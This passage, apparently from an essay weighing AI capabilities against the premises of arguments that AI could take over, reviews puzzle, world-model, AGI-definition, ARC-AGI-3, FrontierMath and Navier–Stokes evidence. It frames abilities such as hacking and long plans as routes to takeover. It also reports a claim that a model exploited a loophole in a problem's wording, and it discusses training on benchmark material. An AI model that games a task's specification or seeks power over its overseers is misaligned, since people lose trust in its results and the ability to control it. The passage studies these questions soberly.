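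If the problem is mostly accumulated error, checking each step should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model that saw only the information needed for that step. They repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, and discarded badly formatted answers as probable mistakes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

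1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is about 34%. With *k* = 4, it is about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that don't write long chains of thought.

This achievement depended on people dividing the task into steps that a model usually gets right. Few real plans come already divided like this, and voting doesn't help when most copies make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues say their work is about carrying out steps, and they leave open how a system could find the right division by itself. The result does show that unreliable models can form a reliable system, so the failure of a single model doesn't show what an organised group of them could do.

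AI models still had trouble with long puzzles in 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and attributed collapse in the Tower of Hanoi to models losing track of the position. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the winning strategy and asked for the position after every move, so that researchers could tell a badly chosen move from a correct move that the model recorded wrongly. Both papers came out by April 2026, before the models that now lead the rankings.

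### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Exams work for people because a few questions can reveal most common misunderstandings. Suppose students misunderstand a concept in only two ways, and the exam has one question to expose each. A student who answers both correctly probably understands the concept. But a model might misunderstand it in a third way that no student would, and still pass the exam.

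*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names this problem after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to recognise examples of them or to produce their own. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

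People can also recite rules they can't apply. Many who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one. Rhyme may be especially hard for a model because tokens carry no direct information about sound. GPT-4o also answered without a long chain of thought in which it could have noticed and corrected the mistake. These objections might explain some of the failures, but a model's high score on a test designed for people is still weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a person.

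### Accurate predictions and inaccurate maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts well has an accurate picture of whatever produced its data. They trained transformers from scratch on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each model received the start, the destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. The best one, trained on random routes, made legal turns 99% of the time.

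They then reconstructed the map that the model's routes implied, adding an imaginary street only when real streets couldn't explain a route. The resulting map contained streets that couldn't physically exist. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. The model also did far worse when they forced it to take detours.

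In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the same model and came to a different conclusion. They found an accurate internal map of Manhattan's intersections, and argue that the model drives down imaginary streets because it fails to keep track of its position. The training rides began 9 moves from their destination, while the test rides typically began 32 moves away. On the longer rides, the model reached its destination 81% of the time, but 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. That share rose to 25.6% with forced detours, which nearly always led away from the destination.

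Beckmann and colleagues make a similar objection to another of Vafa and colleagues' tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both, but it often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the model's score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although its internal state almost always identified the shared intersection correctly. The test therefore measured the difficulty of the rest of the ride as well as the quality of the model's map.

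The dispute matters for fixing the model, since strengthening the signal for its position removed many of the errors. It matters less to a passenger, because a driver with an accurate map can still take a wrong turn after losing track of the car's position. Whichever explanation is right, the model was reliable on rides like those it had trained on and less reliable on others.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, which explains orbits by a force proportional to the masses of two bodies and to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. In their test, called an inductive bias probe, they trained the model further on small sets of examples from a related task and examined how it extended them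 to new cases. A model that had learned Newton's law should extend them in line with it. When they trained the model to predict forces, its predictions didn't follow the law, and the formula that best matched them made no physical sense.

Orbits can be predicted accurately without knowledge of the force behind them. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his description is enough to predict where a planet will be. Training on orbits alone is unlikely to teach a model a force law that would improve its predictions only slightly. Large language models are also trained on thousands of texts that state Newton's law, so the result doesn't show that they would make the same mistake. But it is evidence against the view that any model that predicts well enough must have learned what produced its data, because several different accounts of the world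 can predict the same data well.

### What failures and successes can show

A model may fail a test because of how the test is designed. GPT-4's accuracy in base-9 arithmetic more than doubled when it was given 16 worked examples, and Apple's larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Researchers can guard against this by checking that the model understands the instructions, that the task has a solution, and that people can do it under the same conditions. Few of these experiments included all three checks.

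Counting published failures can't replace controlled experiments. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), which describes itself as the first comprehensive survey of the subject, brings together studies that had mostly examined failures case by case. It doesn't try to settle whether models reason as people do. Such a collection helps developers find weaknesses, but it can't show how often models fail, because it includes only failures. Many of these failures also come from models that companies have since replaced.

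Successes are ambiguous for a different reason. Wu and colleagues published their prompts, and Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so developers of later models could have trained on them by accident or on purpose. A model that gives the right number of kiwis in 2026 may have been trained on an article about the kiwi problem. Changing the numbers doesn't fully solve this, because a model can learn that questions of this type contain a trick. It might also have learned to ignore irrelevant facts in general, which would be a real improvement. To tell which it had learned, researchers would have to test it with a different kind of distraction.

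An invented rule that appeared after a model's training ended makes a better test. Success on it is stronger evidence than failure, because solving a new problem shows that the model can do it at least sometimes, while failing shows only that the model didn't solve it with those instructions, tools and number of tokens. Occasional success is enough for hacking, where an attacker can keep trying, but not for a secret plan that allows only one attempt.

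## Tests designed to measure general intelligence

Most controlled experiments test one ability at a time, but the first takeover premise is about a broad range of abilities. To measure that range, researchers have to define general intelligence, choose tasks and decide how to combine the results. They disagree about all three steps, so the same system can count as generally intelligent under one definition and fall far short under another.

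### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) says that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001.

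In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and Υ(*π*) is its intelligence. An environment *μ* is anything a computer could simulate that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, scaled to at most 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and Σ adds up the weighted rewards for all such environments. Simple environments count for much more than complex ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

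Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that collected the full reward in the simplest one and nothing elsewhere would score 1/8, or 0.125. An agent that collected half the reward in the simplest and the full reward in the other two would score only about 0.095, although it is more versatile. The weights also depend on the programming language, and no general procedure can find the shortest program, so the formula can't give an exact score for any real system. It does match the takeover arguments in measuring what an agent achieves rather than how it thinks.

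OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, someone would have to list the work, value it and compare machines with people on each part. OpenAI's GDPval test covers some of this work, with tasks from dozens of occupations. But according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its model GPT-6 Astra, so the article leaves open whether Astra meets the definition.

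OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a much simpler test: whether an AI system can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one outperforms 90% of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" outperforms 99%. Google DeepMind rated that year's ChatGPT as "emerging", the lowest level, roughly equal to an unskilled person, and rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

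Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, developed this into a profile of ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would give the same private tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the share of those people the system beat on each of the ten faculties. Strength in one faculty couldn't make up for weakness in another, because a system that lagged behind people in any faculty would lack human generality.

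Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with invented systems and give no scores for real ones. They say there are large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers also leave a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, for separate study. Even a perfect profile of a system's abilities would therefore not show whether it might pursue aims against its overseers' wishes.

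### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues did score real models. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. Each ability is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
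| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The tasks include recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day and following a formatting rule agreed that week. Developers work around this weakness by putting old material back into the context window, and they reduce false answers by letting the model search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. But people also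 depend on notebooks and search engines. Whether a system can find and use its knowledge weeks later matters more for the takeover question than where it keeps that knowledge.

In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, not that year's models. Even a large advance in reasoning would change the total score very little. GPT-5 lost two points on induction (finding the principle behind some examples) and one on adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). A model that mastered both but otherwise matched GPT-5 would score 60%.

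The total is an arithmetic mean, so complete failure in one ability costs only 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a zero in any ability makes the whole result zero. This table assumes a perfect score in the other nine abilities:

| Score in the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
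|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every ability, so strengths shouldn't cancel out failures. GPT-5's zero for memory storage gives it a geometric mean of 0%. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends heavily on that number. Using 1% would have given about 39%. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

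Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of many ways of combining the ability scores, from the arithmetic mean to one that penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Penalizing low scores heavily makes sense if every task needs every ability. But a system that couldn't hear would also get a geometric mean of zero, even though hacking and research don't require hearing. The separate scores are more useful for judging the takeover premises, which depend on some abilities much more than others.

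### The first two ARC tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. A program can become excellent at Go through millions of practice games and still be unable to learn anything else. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, therefore consists of puzzles that each follow a different rule. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. One rule might be to recolour the largest shape. Solving the puzzles requires only basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers.

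The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The program searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Training larger language models brought little improvement. Scores rose sharply in 2024, when some contestants trained their models further on each puzzle's examples, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering.

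ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. That year's competition limited contestants' computing power, and the best team scored 24%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The leading companies' reasoning models improved quickly over the same year.

Part of that progress may have come from practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. Its test prompt for Google's Gemini 3 contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, so its training data had probably included a lot of ARC material.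 A model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles needs much less ability to learn on the spot, which is what the test was meant to measure.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to infer them by experimenting and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

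The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test companies' models and half for its contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so that practice on the public games would help less.

The score depends on the number of actions, because a player who learns quickly needs fewer experiments. For each completed level,

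score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is a typical human's number of actions and *a* is the system's. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 1%. Later levels count more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. A model needs 10, 20 and 40 actions for the first three levels, then gets stuck. It scores 100%, 25% and 6.25% on those levels, so its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 15, or about 11%. A low score can therefore mean slow learning as well as failure. To limit the effect of lucky shortcuts, the foundation caps the credit for using fewer actions than the human figure, and no game can score above 100%.

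The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 scores only the actions a model takes in a game, not how long it reasons before each move. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs to learn the game, but not how much computing it uses.

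### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the test was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions on a level as a typical person. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using all the actions allowed, would have scored about 0.27%. These models therefore hardly got past the introductory levels.

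The foundation gave the models no tools and only a short instruction to play and win. It worried that if models used a harness built for these games, their scores would reflect the intelligence of the people who built it. In a variant of one public game, a harness written by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

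In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the foundation's harness handicapped models. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI tested it with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised the record when it became too long. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex. Unlike a harness written for ARC-AGI-3, these settings contain no advice about the games.

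In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. In its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to write down whatever it wanted to remember. The Provider Adapter kept Astra's hidden reasoning and used OpenAI's method of summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
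|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for models released within a few months of each other.

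Astra used the same network in both tests, so the gap shows how much its performance depended on memory between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only some notes from one move to the next. The human testers could remember their own thoughts, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people in this respect. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it too.

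Fears of machine takeover also assume a machine that keeps learning while in use. Within a single game, Astra learned an unfamiliar world well enough to win, but it did so by carrying information from one move to the next, and its parameters didn't change. The test doesn't require a player to keep a skill for months or build on it in a different kind of work.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote maze solvers and programs that checked its predictions against what happened. This fits Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning,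 since Astra built a model of each game and used it to choose actions.

The best AI run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, but ARC Prize paid its human testers only about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. *ARC-AGI-3*'s games are small and predictable, with fixed rules and definite ways to win, while real environments contain opponents who adapt and goals that people dispute.

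*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a model that plays a game in as few actions as a person hasn't necessarily learned the same abstractions or revised its ideas in the same way. The difference wouldn't matter in the game itself, but it could matter if the rules changed halfway through. A better test of adaptation would change a rule after a model had mastered a game and count the actions it needed to recover.

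Another possible explanation for Astra's success is that it trained on similar games. OpenAI could have generated many of them, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles, but outsiders can't check this without access to the training data. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes preparing for them harder but not impossible. Later models have almost no room to improve on the adapter score, so ARC-AGI-3 can now distinguish the best systems only by their scores on its Standard harness or by their costs.

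### Whether AGI has arrived

The *Nature* article in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues claimed that AGI already existed came out in February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3. Their reasoning was an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals:

1. Nobody can observe another person's intelligence directly. People infer it because it best explains how someone handles many different tasks.
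2. Language models also handle many different tasks, including conversation, mathematics, programming and scientific problems.
3. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation for the models' behaviour too.

Chen and colleagues added that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike mind. No person is good at everything, and an intelligent alien might think very differently from people. The researchers also distinguished general intelligence from superintelligence, so their conclusion doesn't imply that a machine could overpower humanity.

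Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that statistical approximation isn't general intelligence, however good it becomes. In their view, success on tests doesn't show that a system has the flexible and reliable competence the term implies, because the system can reproduce patterns in human answers without that competence.

Who is right depends on how plausible the rival explanation is. Exam scores can't settle this, because a model may have trained on millions of similar questions. Unfamiliar games distinguish the two explanations better. The scores below 1% in March seemed to support Quattrociocchi and colleagues, although OpenAI's experiment suggests that the harness partly caused the low scores. Astra's results in September support Chen and colleagues, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

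Executives soon made the same claim about Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells chips to AI developers.

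ARC Prize was more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming" that Astra "is AGI". It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI-3. It found that no test for AGI was generally accepted and that nobody had tried some of the proposed tests on Astra. For the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's results on newer tests were uneven. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

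AGI Society also warns against treating the abilities of different systems as if they belonged to one. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The result is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

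Marcus answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks are:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
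- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

Astra's work on ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to two of these tasks, the ones involving video games and mathematical proofs. It doesn't settle either, because they require success with almost any game and any proof.

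In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the business consultancy Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The arithmetic supports this complaint, since three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a major prize, and a system that completed the other seven would still need one of those three to pass. Hardly any people could meet that standard. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then switched to the tasks in the bet. But Marcus and Brundage published their list in December 2024, ten months before that definition appeared.

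Forrester declares that AGI has arrived, based on a definition it published in August 2025. The definition counts software as AGI if it can pursue goals in different fields and learn new skills, even if its work isn't outstanding. Neither this definition nor Marcus and Brundage's test closely matches the takeover premises. A system could fail Marcus and Brundage's test and still have a skill that brings power, such as hacking, which isn't among the ten tasks. A system that was "barely competent" at everything might meet Forrester's definition without having any such skill.

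## Benchmarks of expert problems and long tasks

A system that was barely competent at everything would be unlikely to take over. The fifth takeover premise requires expert skill in research, hacking and persuasion, and the second requires plans that run for weeks or longer. Researchers test for expert skill with problems that few specialists can solve. Their closest tests of long plans are software tasks that take a person hours or days. By late 2026, several of these tests had become too easy to measure what the best systems could do.

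### Problems with known answers

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its hardest section, Tier 4, to resemble short research projects. Every problem has a definite answer, such as a particular number, so a program can mark it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, models may run code and search the web, including for papers, because the problems aren't public.

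When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a corrected version:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8% |
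| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The last three scores come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, as reproduced by the software company Vellum. They aren't strictly comparable with the earlier scores, because Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026. The errors probably lowered the earlier scores, since a marking program with a wrong answer on file rejects a correct solution. The errors can't explain the differences between the last three models, which were all tested on the corrected version.

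OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models trained on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic has no such access, yet its Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

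The number of attempts affects the score too. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in a single run, but it solved eight if a success in either of two runs counts. Since the program checks only the final answer, a model can get full marks by guessing a pattern that it couldn't prove.

Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects, with 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred fields. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published it in January 2025. They kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which partly explains why the first scores were below 10%. Anthropic now reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, according to TecAdmin (2026). Most of the questions are public, so a model that can search the web might find some of the answers there.

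In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra led on FrontierMath but came last on Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. If that is right, a model could score close to 100% only by reproducing the exam's mistakes.

Models score lower on factual recall when wrong answers lose points. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, which matches the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed with a confidence threshold of 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the test's scale of −100 to +100, the best score when Google released the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model would score 54 if, for example, it got 70% right, got 16% wrong and declined the rest.

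### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. But someone has to confirm that the problem was unsolved and that the new solution is correct.

In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was useful to mathematicians, but GPT-5 hadn't discovered anything new.

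Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did produce a new result, a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, so that for large enough *n* it would stay below *n*^1.01, or *n* to any other fixed power above 1. The disproof means that some arrangements exceed this limit.

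Epoch AI also tests models on a set of unsolved Erdős problems. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* describes Astra's gain on this set as small but real, even though Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath. The people who wrote FrontierMath's problems could solve them, but no mathematician or earlier model has solved the open Erdős problems.

Independent testers found uneven results in June 2026. A team of mathematicians called First Proof collected research problems from many fields and paid experts to grade the answers over two days at Harvard. The team allowed only publicly available models, so the entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the models' best work was still improving but that they also produced much worthless text, which experts had to sort through.

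OpenAI announced ten more results around the start of August. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but that it didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. One mathematician objected in Scientific American that OpenAI's publicity also left out recent human progress on one of the problems.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

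Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly and obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system found such a flow, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

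The successful group of about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. If every agent had worked the whole time, they would have worked a combined total of about 100 years. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

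According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians generally accept the proof because the Lean code compiled, but they find the 166-page manuscript almost unreadable and have learned little from it so far. NPR estimates the cost of the computing at $6 million to $10 million.

Lean can't check whether a proven statement is the one mathematicians care about. The official wording of the Navier-Stokes problem allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof depends on a carefully designed one. Most experts want to know whether a singularity can form without any such force, which remains an open question. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't answer this question. He says the model exploited a loophole.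 But OpenAI had given different groups of agents different versions of the problem, including those that allow a force, so the agents didn't have to discover the loophole.

People also chose the problem, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without friction, people moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. People also used OpenAI's coding agent to combine the groups' most useful ideas. The proof is strong evidence of research ability, but weaker evidence that a system could run a long project alone.

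It is also hard to tell how much the system drew on other people's research. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot, and Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew about their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

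### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group addresses one problem, the model produced publishable work on about 9% of them, though some of these results are only partial solutions.

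The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland considers this unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI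 said it found the problems with the manuscripts in an internal audit.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), an article from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that no computer has checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model can't solve.

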